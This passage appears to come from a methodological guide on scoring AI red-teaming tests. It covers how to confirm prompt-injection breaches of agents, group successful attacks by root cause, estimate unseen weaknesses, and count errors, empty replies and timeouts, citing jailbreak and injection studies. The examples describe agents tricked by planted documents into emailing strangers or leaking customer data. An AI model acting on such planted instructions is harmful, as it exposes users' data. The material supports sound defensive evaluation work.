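Erez and colleagues had a third model check the responses in more detail, without seeing the earlier labels. Replacing garak's judges where they were unreliable raised agreement with this third model from 72% to 89%. They also estimated that reported scores could vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. The accuracy figures depend on how good the third model is, though a comparison with human labels supported its judgments.

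### What it takes to confirm a breach

When the target is an agent, the team can often check what it did instead of interpreting what it wrote. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teaming system from Google that confirms a prompt injection only if the harmful action took place and the record links it to the planted text. Code verifies the action from the agent's tool calls. Requiring that link rules out cases where the agent made a harmful mistake on its own.

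Gray Swan's competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, had a stricter definition of success. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, code checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but the official attack success rate against it was 8.5%, because many attacks failed the second check. The 16% is useful for judging how often the agent does damage, and the 8.5% for judging how often it does damage that users won't notice.

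The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the response and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and had 8,648 successes, so the success rate was 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

### When two breaches have the same cause

In the earlier hypothetical test with 20 goals and 100 attempts, a human reader confirms all 12 breaches. The target is a customer-service agent, and the red team traces the breaches to three causes. The agent follows instructions it finds in documents, its email tool accepts any recipient, and its output filter does not scan attachments.

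| Goal | Breaches | Follows documents | Any recipient | Unscanned attachments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose also that the attacker used the same text twice and otherwise wrote a new one each time, and that the 12 breaches involved four techniques, meaning general ways of constructing an attack. The headline now depends on how the team groups the breaches:

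| Grouping | Headline | Groups with only one breach |
|---|---|---:|
| None | 12 successful attacks | |
| Exact text | 11 different attacks | 10 |
| Goal | 6 goals breached | 3 |
| Technique | 4 working techniques | 1 |
| Root cause | 3 vulnerabilities | 1 |

Grouping by exact text is easy to automate, but a prompt with one changed comma counts as a new attack. Grouping by goal shows what an attacker can achieve but not how much repair work is needed, because one weakness can let the attacker reach several goals, and fixing it may leave other ways to reach them. If the developer stops the agent from following instructions in documents, eight of the 12 breaches disappear, but the attacker can still reach three of the six goals. Goal 1 is among them, because one of its four breaches came through the email tool.

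Grouping by technique shows how varied the attacks were. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts prompt injections using a published scheme of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. It reports both the success rate and technique coverage, the share of these categories with at least one successful attack. Against one open-weight model, its tool covered more than 90% of the techniques, while none of the three rival tools covered more than 65%. One rival still had a higher success rate at equal cost.

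The comparison could favor their tool, because the tool writes its attacks from the same list of techniques they use to score it. To reduce this risk, they labeled every successful attack from its text alone, regardless of the technique the attacker had intended, and also measured variety without using the list.

Two breaches share a root cause if one fix would remove both. Developers need this grouping to plan repairs, but it is the hardest to apply because they have to make the fix, replay each saved attack several times and see which ones stop working.

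The answer also depends on what counts as one fix. Retraining the whole model might stop all 12 attacks, but it wouldn't be useful to count them as one vulnerability for that reason, so the team should consider the narrowest fix that would work. Some breaches need two weaknesses at once. If a planted document tells the agent to email a stranger, the developer can stop the attack by making the agent ignore the document or by restricting the email tool. The team should record both causes, because otherwise the count would depend on which one was fixed first.

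He and colleagues use a compromise that software can compute, counting each combination of harmful outcome, injection method and location of the planted text as one unique vulnerability. When their system only built on ideas from its initial analysis of the agent, 45.5% of its tests succeeded and it found 24 unique vulnerabilities. When it only looked for new ideas, fewer of its tests succeeded (40.0%), but it found 81 unique vulnerabilities.

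Whether we count successful tests or unique vulnerabilities can also change which defense looks best. Without a defense, attacks on the full system succeeded in 52.4% of tests. The defense PI-Guard lowered this to 42.0%, and another, MELON, only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard.

A single root cause can still produce many of these combinations. If an agent obeys any text it reads, and the attacker can pursue five outcomes using four methods and three places to plant the text, that one weakness could appear as 60 unique vulnerabilities.

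### The precedent of software fuzzing

Software testers had the same problem years earlier with fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs until it crashes. A fuzzer can produce thousands of crashes in a day, so researchers needed an automatic way to tell which ones were new. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, treated a crash as unique if the input took a new route through the program's code.

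Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked this method against the actual bugs. They fuzzed an old version of a small program, then applied all the patches its developers had written since. If a patch stopped a group of inputs from crashing the program, they counted the group as one bug. AFL counted 57,142 unique crashes, and nine patches stopped nearly all of them.

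A more careful method compares stack traces, which list the functions that were running when a program crashed, each called by the next. Testers treat crashes with the same top entries as one bug. This reduced the count to 595, still 66 times too high.

The method can count one bug as two, or two bugs as one. The first error happens when the tester compares many entries of the list and one faulty function is called from two places in the program. The second happens when the tester compares only a few entries and two different faulty functions cause a crash at the same later step. About 16% of the stack-trace signatures matched more than one bug. One of the nine bugs had caused only two crashes, and both had signatures that also belonged to other bugs, so a tester who discarded duplicates could have missed it entirely.

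*Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) still used stack traces to count bugs because AFL's default method overcounts them, but noted that stack traces don't work for a type of crash that corrupts the trace itself.

The miscounts also distorted comparisons between fuzzers. AFLFast, a newer version of AFL, found many more "unique" crashes than the original, but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run. For red teams, grouping responses by attack text can count the same weakness many times, as AFL's method did with bugs. Grouping them by a coarse list of techniques can hide a rare weakness in a common group, as short stack traces can do with bugs.

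Klees and colleagues worked with small, specific patches and crashes that were easy to recognize, advantages that red teams lack. Even so, they couldn't explain why certain patches had stopped four of the crashes, and 98 inputs still crashed the newest version.

### Thousands of copies of a few attacks

When successful attacks on the same model in the same scenario had identical text, the Arena's organizers kept only one, which left 8,648 successes. They then built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks by sampling up to nine successes for each pairing of model and scenario. The cap keeps easy targets from dominating the benchmark, but it doesn't merge attacks that differ by a few words.

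A search for near-duplicates in the benchmark found 63 successful attacks from one participant, all built on the same template. They worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The count is therefore 63 by exact text, 21 by scenario and one by template. There could be more than one root cause, since the nine models come from different developers and need separate fixes.

Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, but an average attempt used about four of them, so the groups overlap and their counts can't be added up. Some participants used one strategy repeatedly, which skewed the success rates for individual strategies. The researchers wrote that it was unclear how to remove this repetition, and they left the data unchanged.

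Repetition among successful attacks matters beyond the headline figure, because developers train their models on these attacks to make them more resistant. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an experiment in which a team from the University of Waterloo and two other universities ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

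The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11 of 40.

The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to attackers that reuse one trick with new wording. Both tools have a mechanism that is supposed to force variety, but it only measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' own measure, both collections stopped adding much that was new early on.

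Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because simple attacks already worked on them. The two collections also differed in more than variety, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. But the larger collection led to the weaker defense in three of the four setups. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from another team, in which training on additional attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

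The Waterloo team's remedy, a system called PIPETTE, groups successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before.

### Reproduction rate and severity

To decide which of the three vulnerabilities to fix first, the developer needs to know each one's reproduction rate (how often a saved attack works again in a frozen replay) and severity (how bad the outcome is).

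The reproduction rate has to be measured on new attempts. Red teams save attacks that worked, and some of those worked only by luck, so counting the original attempt makes the rate too high. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks in their benchmark, many failed even against the model they had originally worked on. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

In the hypothetical test, the attachment weakness appeared in one of three completed attempts at goal 6, which looks like a rate of 33%. Suppose the team now replays one saved attack for each cause 50 times:

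| Cause | Breaches in the test | Successful replays | Worst outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Follows documents | 8 | 30 of 50 | Sends a customer an unwanted email |
| Any recipient | 3 | 11 of 50 | Reveals one customer's address |
| Unscanned attachments | 1 | 2 of 50 | Reveals the whole customer list |

The attachment attack works only 4% of the time, but it does by far the most harm. An attacker who can try it 50 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. Ranking the causes by number of breaches would put this attack last.

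Counts of distinct vulnerabilities don't measure severity either. In one test by He and colleagues, the agent gave an attacker lasting access to private code repositories, and in another it invited outsiders into a company's chat workspace. Each counts as one vulnerability, but the first is probably worse because the access continues after the conversation ends and the user may never notice it.

### Estimating how many weaknesses remain unseen

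The number of weaknesses a red team has found only once gives a hint of how many it hasn't found. Further testing will mostly find the same weaknesses again if nearly all of them have already turned up many times. But if many have turned up just once, the team has probably missed others by chance.

The Good-Turing estimator makes this precise. Take the n attempts in a test and set one aside. If it revealed a weakness that no other attempt revealed, then it would have been a new discovery for someone who had seen only the rest. The share of attempts for which this is true is therefore an estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal something new:

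U = f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of weaknesses seen exactly once. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they have yet to find, and *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing by treating routes through the program as species. Twelve hours into one fuzzing session, 447 routes had appeared exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new route was about 7 in a million. After another 12 hours, it was 0.8 in a million. A tester can use this figure to decide when to stop.

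In the hypothetical test, one root cause appeared only once in 82 completed attempts, so the chance that the next completed attempt reveals a new cause is about 1.2%. The chance that the next breach has a new cause is 1 in 12, or about 8%. Both estimates are rough because they rest on a single observation, and a second cause seen only once would double them.

The estimates also depend on how breaches are grouped. Ten of the 11 attack texts appeared only once, so grouping by exact text would put the chance that the next breach is "new" at 83%, and the team would seem to have barely started. Grouping too coarsely would make that chance look too low. False alarms also distort the estimate, because a response that the judge flagged by mistake often resembles no other and looks like a weakness seen once. The team should therefore confirm breaches before counting them.

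The estimate applies only to more testing of the same kind. An attacker that keeps reusing one trick will find few weaknesses that appear only once, which makes the unseen share look small even if other tricks would work. In an example from Damianakis and Psounis, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one technique. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique. In the fuzzing study by Klees and colleagues, three of the nine bugs appeared in every run, but no single run found all nine, so separate runs with fresh starting points can reveal more than one long run.

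If a test finds no breaches, f₁ is zero and the formula gives a zero chance of finding a weakness, however short the test was. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) solves this by counting all kinds of program behavior, including harmless ones. A new kind of failure is also a new kind of behavior, so the chance of seeing a new kind of behavior is an upper limit on the chance of seeing a new kind of failure. A red team could sort an agent's responses by which tools it used and how it refused. If four of these kinds each appeared only once in 200 attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of breach would be at most 2%.

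## How to treat runs that end in an error

How to score an attempt that ends in an error depends on what caused the error. If the judge crashed, it is not yet known whether the attack worked. If the target's safety filter blocked the request and returned an error code, the attack failed and the attempt counts as defended.

Counting runs that end in an error as failures, rather than excluding them, can reverse a ranking of attackers. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four language models each attacked the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three of the server's services in 85 of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, so Gemini looks more reliable if every attempt counts. But overload errors at Anthropic cut short all 39 of Claude's other attempts. If those are excluded, Claude succeeded in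 61 of 61. That rate is probably too high, because attempts that needed more calls to the model had more chances to hit an error, so excluding interrupted attempts favors quick successes.

Erdem at first mistook errors for refusals because the test software recorded almost any failed call to Anthropic's API as a refusal by the model. An early draft of the paper reported a refusal rate of 42% for Claude, but when Erdem checked the full logs, he found that all 91 recorded refusals were overload errors.

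### Whose failure was it?

Sorting an error by its source usually settles how to count the attempt:

| Source | Example | How to count the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Protective filter | It blocks the request and returns an error code | Defended |
| Target | The agent crashes halfway through its task | Breach if it had already reached the goal, otherwise usually no verdict |
| Attacker | The attacker model refuses to write an attack | No verdict |
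| Judge | It returns no usable score | Judge the saved response again |
| Test software | Its password for the target's API has expired | No verdict until someone fixes the fault and repeats the attempt |

Judge failures are the easiest errors to fix, because the target has already responded. In the hypothetical test with 20 goals and 100 attempts, three of the ten errors were judge failures. The red team can send the three saved responses to the judge again or grade them by hand. If one is a breach and two are defended, the test has 13 breaches, 72 defended attempts and 15 without a verdict. Rerunning the three attempts would be a mistake, because the target would produce new responses and any breach among the old ones would not be counted.

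Automatic retries can cause this without anyone noticing. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, if the tester has turned on retries, a failed call to the judge can make Inspect rerun the whole attempt, including the target's answer. If the judge replies but Inspect can't read a verdict in the reply, Inspect marks the attempt as unscored and doesn't retry it.

### Cases that are hard to sort

A filter can report a block with an error code, which looks like a malfunction, or with a normal status code and a flag inside the response, which looks like an ordinary answer. Palo Alto Networks' red-teaming product can't detect the second kind by itself, according to its documentation page *Error Signals*, so testers have to write code that recognizes it for their own target. The product records a recognized block and moves on, but it retries after a rate limit or a temporary failure of the target.

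Treating blocks as errors makes a filter look harmful. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 20 succeed, a filter blocks 40 and the model refuses the other 40. If the tester leaves out the blocked attempts as errors, the success rate rises from 20% to 33% (20 out of 60). A filter that blocked more of the failing attacks would raise the rate further. But a block counts as a defense only if the filter is part of the target. If the filter belongs to a hosting service that the finished product won't use, the tester learns nothing about the product from the block.

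Crashes that the attack itself causes are harder to classify. If the goal was to put the service out of action, the crash is a breach. If the goal was to extract private data, the attacker got nothing, but because of the crash rather than the target's defenses. The attempt should then have no verdict, and the red team should report the crash as a separate finding, because an attacker who can crash the target at will has found a different kind of weakness. If a frozen replay of the saved attack crashes the target every time, bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

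Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart* warns that the toolkit's default attacker model can decline to attack. How to treat a run in which this happens depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test of the target should leave the run out, because no attack took place, while a comparison of attackers should count it as a failure, because the attacker performed poorly.

The same goes for attackers that produce unusable text. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports how often several models fooled probes, which are small detectors that read another model's internal signals. The rates exclude attacker output that the software couldn't parse, which was typically about 30% of the output from one attacker, GPT-OSS-120B. That model fooled the probe in 19% of the valid cases, and counting the invalid ones as failures would lower this to roughly 13%. Excluding them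 is reasonable in that paper, whose subject is the probes, but in a ranking of attackers the 19% would overstate GPT-OSS-120B's performance.

Finally, an attempt may reach its goal and then crash. In eight of its 39 interrupted attempts, Claude had already broken into one or two of the three services. If the goal had been to break into any one service, those eight would count as breaches despite the later error. Strands Agents applies this rule to attackers that give up partway.

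Keeping interrupted runs that have already breached and dropping the other interrupted runs is right for a list of findings, but it can inflate a success rate, because a crash can prevent a late breach but can't undo an early one. Suppose 20 of 100 runs would reach their goal if none were interrupted, ten in the first half of the conversation and ten in the second. A fault unrelated to the attack stops half of the runs at the midpoint. Five of these 50 runs have already breached, so the tester keeps them and drops the other 45. The 50 complete runs contain ten breaches, so the measured rate is 15 out of 55, or 27%, instead of 20%. Leaving out all 50 interrupted runs gives the correct 20%, and the five early breaches can still go on the list of findings.

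### What red-teaming tools do with errors

Inspect separates three scoring outcomes: the judge returns a verdict, scoring fails with an error, or the judge finishes without a verdict, which leaves the attempt unscored. Only verdicts count toward the rate. In UK AISI's example of four test questions, the model gets one right and one wrong, the third ends in a scoring error, and the judge's reply on the fourth can't be parsed. The reported accuracy is one out of two. If the third had instead failed while the model was still working, and the tester had chosen to score unfinished work, it could have counted as wrong and lowered the accuracy to one out of three.

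Inspect also treats unusable output differently depending on whether it came from the model under test or the judge. If the model under test ignores the required answer format, its answer is marked wrong and stays in the denominator. If the judge's output is garbled, the attempt is unscored. An empty reply or a detected refusal can be labeled "no answer", which by default is worth zero and also stays in the denominator. In a red-team test that scores a successful attack as one, an empty reply with this label therefore counts as a failed attack.

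When a content filter stops the model, Inspect by default treats this as a refusal and scores whatever the agent produced. Testers can change this setting so that refusals become errors, as UK AISI's guide to error handling explains. In a red-team test, this change would produce the 33% mistake described above, unless the tester also scored the errors.

When each goal has several attempts, Inspect averages them before it counts unscored items, so the count can miss unscored attempts. A goal with one success and one unscored attempt gets a perfect score and counts as fully scored. In the hypothetical test, every goal had at least two verdicts, so even if Inspect had marked all 18 attempts without a verdict as unscored, its summary would show 20 scored goals and no unscored ones.

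Strands Agents leaves errored attacks out of the attack success rate and prints their number next to it, as in the sample report "3 of 5 attacks breached (60.0%, 1 errored excluded)". The results also contain a field called "passed", which is true for every errored attack. A developer who computes the rate from that field would get 3 out of 6, or 50%, so Strands Agents tells users to read the "state" field instead. The toolkit retries calls that the model provider has throttled but, according to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, not crashed targets or failed judge calls.

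A version of PyRIT's code from before release 0.15.0 lacks the "error" outcome that DefectDojo describes. In older records, "undetermined" results can include both attacks that never finished and finished attacks that the judge couldn't classify, so anyone combining old and new PyRIT results should check the "undetermined" ones.

PyRIT also handles empty responses differently from Inspect. Microsoft's *Resiliency and Retry* lists them, along with rate limits, as temporary faults, and by default PyRIT sends the request again, up to ten times. If the response was empty because a filter blocked the request, these retries give the attack extra chances that it wouldn't get in Inspect. An attack that got an answer only after several tries still counts as completed in the final result, so testers have to look for the retries in the log.

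### Three ways to count the gaps

Some attempts will still lack a verdict after the red team has sorted the errors and repaired what it can. There are three simple ways to count them, and the table applies each to all 18 attempts without a verdict in the original hypothetical test, before any repairs. Eight of these are timeouts, which raise further questions about time and budget limits.

| Attempts without a verdict | Rate per attempt | Goals breached at least once |
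|---|---:|---:|
| Count as defended | 12 of 100 (12%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Exclude | 12 of 82 (14.6%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Count as breached | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Counting errors as defended makes sense when the same errors would occur in real use. If an agent's email tool fails one time in ten for everybody, it also fails one time in ten for attackers, so the lower attack success rate is the one they would achieve. But errors caused by the test itself wouldn't stop real attackers, and counting them as defended makes the agent look safer the more often the test breaks.

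*Validity of Scan Reports Despite Logged Errors* (Karuppiah, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, describes an extreme case. An automated red-team scan logged errors but still produced a report, which gave an attack success rate of zero in every test. A Microsoft moderator found that the prompts had never reached the target, because the cloud project was unavailable and requests in every risk category had failed. The moderator recommended treating the report as invalid.

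Excluding errors avoids this, because a test with no verdicts then has no rate. Exclusion gives an accurate rate if errors are equally common among attempts that would have succeeded and attempts that would have failed. An outage at the model provider often comes close to meeting this condition, but a crash in the tool that the attacker was trying to misuse probably doesn't.

The 30% is an upper limit, not an estimate, because it counts every attempt without a verdict as a breach. If a developer will release the product only when fewer than 35% of attempts succeed, the hypothetical target qualifies however the missing attempts would have ended. If the threshold is 20%, the target qualifies under the first two rules but not the third, so the team has to recover more verdicts before it can decide.

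The first and third rules together give the range of results possible if every planned attempt had finished, which is 12% to 30% of attempts and 30% to 50% of goals. For the per-attempt rate, the width of this range always equals the share of attempts without a verdict, here 18%. The remaining 82% is the coverage.

A paper should state how it counts runs that end in an error and apply that rule throughout. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested agents in 215 scenarios with attacks that a language model wrote afresh each time. The attacker failed to produce a valid attack in up to 14 scenarios per model. One part of the paper excludes these failures from the denominator, and another counts them as failed attacks. For a model with 14 such failures and 172 successful attacks, the success rate would be 86% with the failures excluded and 80% with them counted. This difference wouldn't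 affect the paper's main finding, since the rates for the eight models range from 32% to 81%, but it could change the order of models with similar rates.

Coverage can also be a minimum requirement. Some red-teaming software fails a test by default when fewer than 80% of the attacks received a verdict, regardless of the success rate. The hypothetical test would just pass, with 82%, but its coverage varies widely by goal: 100% for goals 11 to 20, 60% for goals 4 to 6 and only 40% for goals 7 to 10. If the 18 gaps had fallen at random among the 100 attempts, the chance of none falling in goals 11 to 20 would be less than one in 250,000. A single outage while the team was testing goals 4 to 10 could explain the pattern, but so could something about those goals that makes the target crash or stall.

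### When errors depend on the outcome

Suppose 20% of attempts succeed, but half of those crash before the judge scores them. This could happen if the attack makes an agent send a huge file and the test software runs out of memory while saving it. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 are breaches, but the judge scores only 100 of them, along with the 800 defended attempts. Excluding errors makes the reported rate 100 out of 900, or 11%.

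The rate in this test is little more than half the true rate, even though coverage looks good at 90%. The other two rules give a range of 10% to 20%, and the true rate is at the upper end.

If a is the true success rate, b the share of breaches that lose their verdict and d the share of defended attempts that lose theirs, then excluding errors gives on average:

reported rate = a(1 − b) / (a(1 − b) + (1 − a)(1 − d))

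When b and d are equal, they cancel and the reported rate is a, even if half of all attempts are missing. In the crash example, b is 0.5 and d is zero. In the earlier filter example, b is zero and d is 0.5, which gives the 33%. The number of errors therefore matters less than whether b and d differ.

A tester usually can't observe b and d, because the outcomes of the missing attempts are unknown, but indirect checks are possible. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) measures how planted documents mislead a model that looks up its answers in a document collection. In one part of the experiment, 271 questions (9.1%) still ended in API errors after reruns. The model had also been given the same questions without any attack, so the paper compares its no-attack results on the questions that ended in errors with those on the rest. The model answered 38.4% of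 the questions correctly in one group and 39.5% in the other, a difference that chance easily explains.

This suggests that the lost questions weren't unusually easy or hard. It doesn't show that they would have been as vulnerable to the attack as the others, so the paper calls the check necessary but not sufficient. An error that occurs only when the attack works wouldn't affect results obtained without an attack.

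### Why retries don't remove the bias

In the crash example, repeating each errored attempt until it gets a verdict doesn't change the result, even though no verdicts are missing at the end. Each new try has a 10% chance of a recorded breach, an 80% chance of a recorded defense and a 10% chance of another crash. The chance that the eventual verdict is a breach is therefore 10 out of 90, which is again 11%.

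Retries also make the problem harder to see. One retry per error raises coverage from 90% to 99%, with 11% of attempts recorded as breaches, 88% as defenses and 1% without a verdict. The range from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic count is then 11% to 12%, which doesn't include the true rate of 20%. The tester should therefore calculate the range from the first tries and save every error that led to a retry.

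UK AISI warns in its guide for Inspect users that if a bug affects only certain kinds of input, retrying after errors gives those inputs more tries than the rest, which could raise their chance of success. It advises testers to check afterwards whether retried attempts had significantly different results from the others.

This check detects some biases and misses others. If every goal in the crash example is equally hard, 11% of retried attempts end in a breach, the same as for the other attempts, so the check shows no bias. Suppose instead that the attack succeeds 40% of the time on half the goals and never on the rest. Then only attempts at the vulnerable goals crash, and 25% of their retries end in a recorded breach, compared with 11% of the attempts that got a verdict the first time. The tester would notice that difference.

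Retrying is harmless when a provider has rejected a request because of a rate limit, since the target hasn't seen the message and its response can't have caused the error. Once the target has started to answer, retrying is risky. The tester should first save everything the target has written and done, and check whether the breach has already happened.

### A study with many empty replies

In the largest test described here, the treatment of missing replies changes how two models compare. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety, and four methods of attack:

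- TAP, a tree search, tries many wordings and develops the ones that seem to work best.
- PAIR rewrites a request repeatedly in response to the target's refusals.
- PAP rephrases the request once, using a persuasion technique, and gets no feedback.
- H4RM3L disguises the request in fixed ways, for example by encoding it.

Franco used open-weight models without the usual safety restrictions as attackers, so that attackers' refusals wouldn't affect the results. A scoring model flagged possible successes, and five judge models from five companies then reviewed them. An attempt counted as a breach if at least four of the five judges rated the response harmful.

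| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| PAP | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| PAIR | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | not run |
| H4RM3L | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |

A bug in the test software stopped the PAIR test of Fable 5 after 27 of 55 subcategories, which explains one of the smaller denominators. Five of the ten main categories are missing entirely. Franco describes both the 177 breaches and the 4.70% breach rate as lower bounds. That is right for the number of breaches, since more testing could only have added to it, but the rate could have risen or fallen because the untested subcategories may be easier or harder to attack.

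Only TAP and PAP ran in full against all three models. Their combined success rate was 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, so the newest model did worst. The Fable 5.1 result is less certain than the others because Franco tested that model months later with a different attacker model. This doesn't affect the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

The models also differed in how often they replied at all. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of these attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. An empty response can't be harmful, so silence lowers a model's success rate. Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only attempts that got a reply:

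| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAP, attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under TAP shrinks from 3.5 percentage points to 0.4. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this attack came almost entirely from declining to reply.

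Readers can't reproduce these figures from the published reply rates, because those combine the two attacks. Dividing Fable 5's 5.02% by its overall reply rate of 56.1% gives 9.0%, not 9.74%. The recalculated rates imply reply rates of about 84% under TAP and 98% under PAP for Opus 4.8, 52% and 61% for Fable 5, and 73% and 80% for Fable 5.1. Each model's two rates average to its published rate, so the calculation is consistent.

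The paper overstates two results. It says that the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under TAP is "exactly zero" once empty replies are excluded, but its own figures are 9.74% and 12.07%. It also says that the recalculation "changes nothing" under PAP, but the ratio of Opus 4.8's success rate to Fable 5's fell from 7.1 to 4.4. That gap is still large enough to support the main conclusion that the models differ much more in how they handle persuasion than in how they handle search.

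### Is silence a defense?

Franco argues that refusal rate and robustness are different quantities. A model that often gives no answer will do well in such a test even if it is no harder to break when it does answer. If its developer later makes it less evasive, some of the attacks that now get no answer might succeed.

An attacker, however, gains nothing from an empty reply. On the same requests, TAP got 667 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 393 from Fable 5. Those counts are the right ones for estimating how much harm a deployed model would do under this attack. If a filter caused the empty replies, it is part of the target, and excluding the attempts it stopped removes one of the target's defenses from the test.

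Each model's recalculated rate also covers only the requests that model answered, although Franco describes the difference under PAP as one among "prompts they all answered". Comparing rates over different sets of requests can mislead. Suppose two models each give 100 harmful answers to the same 1,000 requests. The first answers the other 900 harmlessly, while the second answers 400 harmlessly and gives no reply to 500. Among attempts with a reply, the success rate is 10% for the first model and 20% for the second, although the attacker gets the same number of harmful answers from both. Limiting the comparison to requests that both models answered would remove this difference in selection but would cover only part of the test.

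Whether a missing reply should count as a defense depends on what caused it, and the published totals don't separate deliberate blocks from technical faults. The cybersecurity results under TAP suggest deliberate blocks, since the attacker succeeded 83 times against Opus 4.8 but only four times against Fable 5 and eight times against Fable 5.1. A filter for that topic would explain the difference, but so would better training. Reply rates for each category would help distinguish the two.

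A more direct test is to resend a sample of the unanswered requests. If a random fault stopped Fable 5 from answering 44% of the time on each try, only about three requests in 10,000 would still be unanswered after ten tries. An attacker could get past such a fault by retrying, so the tester should treat it as an error. If the same requests go unanswered all ten times while harmless ones get replies, the target is almost certainly blocking them, and the tester should count the attempts in the denominator as defended.

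## How to treat runs that time out

In the hypothetical test, eight of the 18 attempts without a verdict were timeouts, meaning a limit on time, turns, tokens or money cut them off. How to count a timeout depends on what used up the limit.

If a run ends because the attacker used up its budget, the attempt is complete. For example, if the red team allows 30 turns and the target resists through all of them, the attempt counts as defended within 30 turns. The team should state that limit next to the result, because the attacker might have succeeded on turn 31.

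If a run times out because the infrastructure was slow, it counts as neither a success nor a failure. When the model provider's servers take ten minutes to answer each message, a 30-minute limit leaves the attacker with only three messages. A real attacker could come back when the servers are faster.

An attack can also cause a timeout by making the target hang or consume excessive resources, for example when an agent gets stuck in a loop of tool calls. Such a timeout follows the same rule as a crash that an attack causes. It can be a breach if the red team's goals include denial of service, which means making a system unavailable or too expensive to run. Otherwise, the attempt has no verdict.

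A team that tests for denial of service has to define it before the test starts. For example, it could count an attack as successful if one request keeps the agent busy for ten times as long as the slowest ordinary request. Without a definition, the number of breaches depends on a time limit that somebody chose for convenience, and a two-minute limit would produce far more breaches than a one-hour limit. The team should also define whose service an attack must disrupt. An attack that stalls only the attacker's own conversation doesn't affect other users, although the operator may still pay for the wasted tokens.

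### Finding the cause

The most useful evidence of why an attempt timed out is a log of how long it waited for servers and how many turns it completed. If an attempt ran for 30 minutes, waited for 25 of them and completed three turns, the infrastructure was probably slow. The pattern of timeouts across the test also helps. Dreadnode, which makes red-teaming software, tells users to look for timeouts on specific inputs and for many failures in quick succession, which are a sign of rate limits.

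If the log is unclear, the team can replay the saved attack several times with a much longer limit. A replay that finishes quickly suggests that the original delay was temporary. If every replay hangs, the attack is the likely cause. If the conversation continues normally past the old limit, the attacker had probably run out of time. If a replay breaches the target at minute 50, the original verdict stands, but the target's resistance for 30 minutes is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker with an hour.

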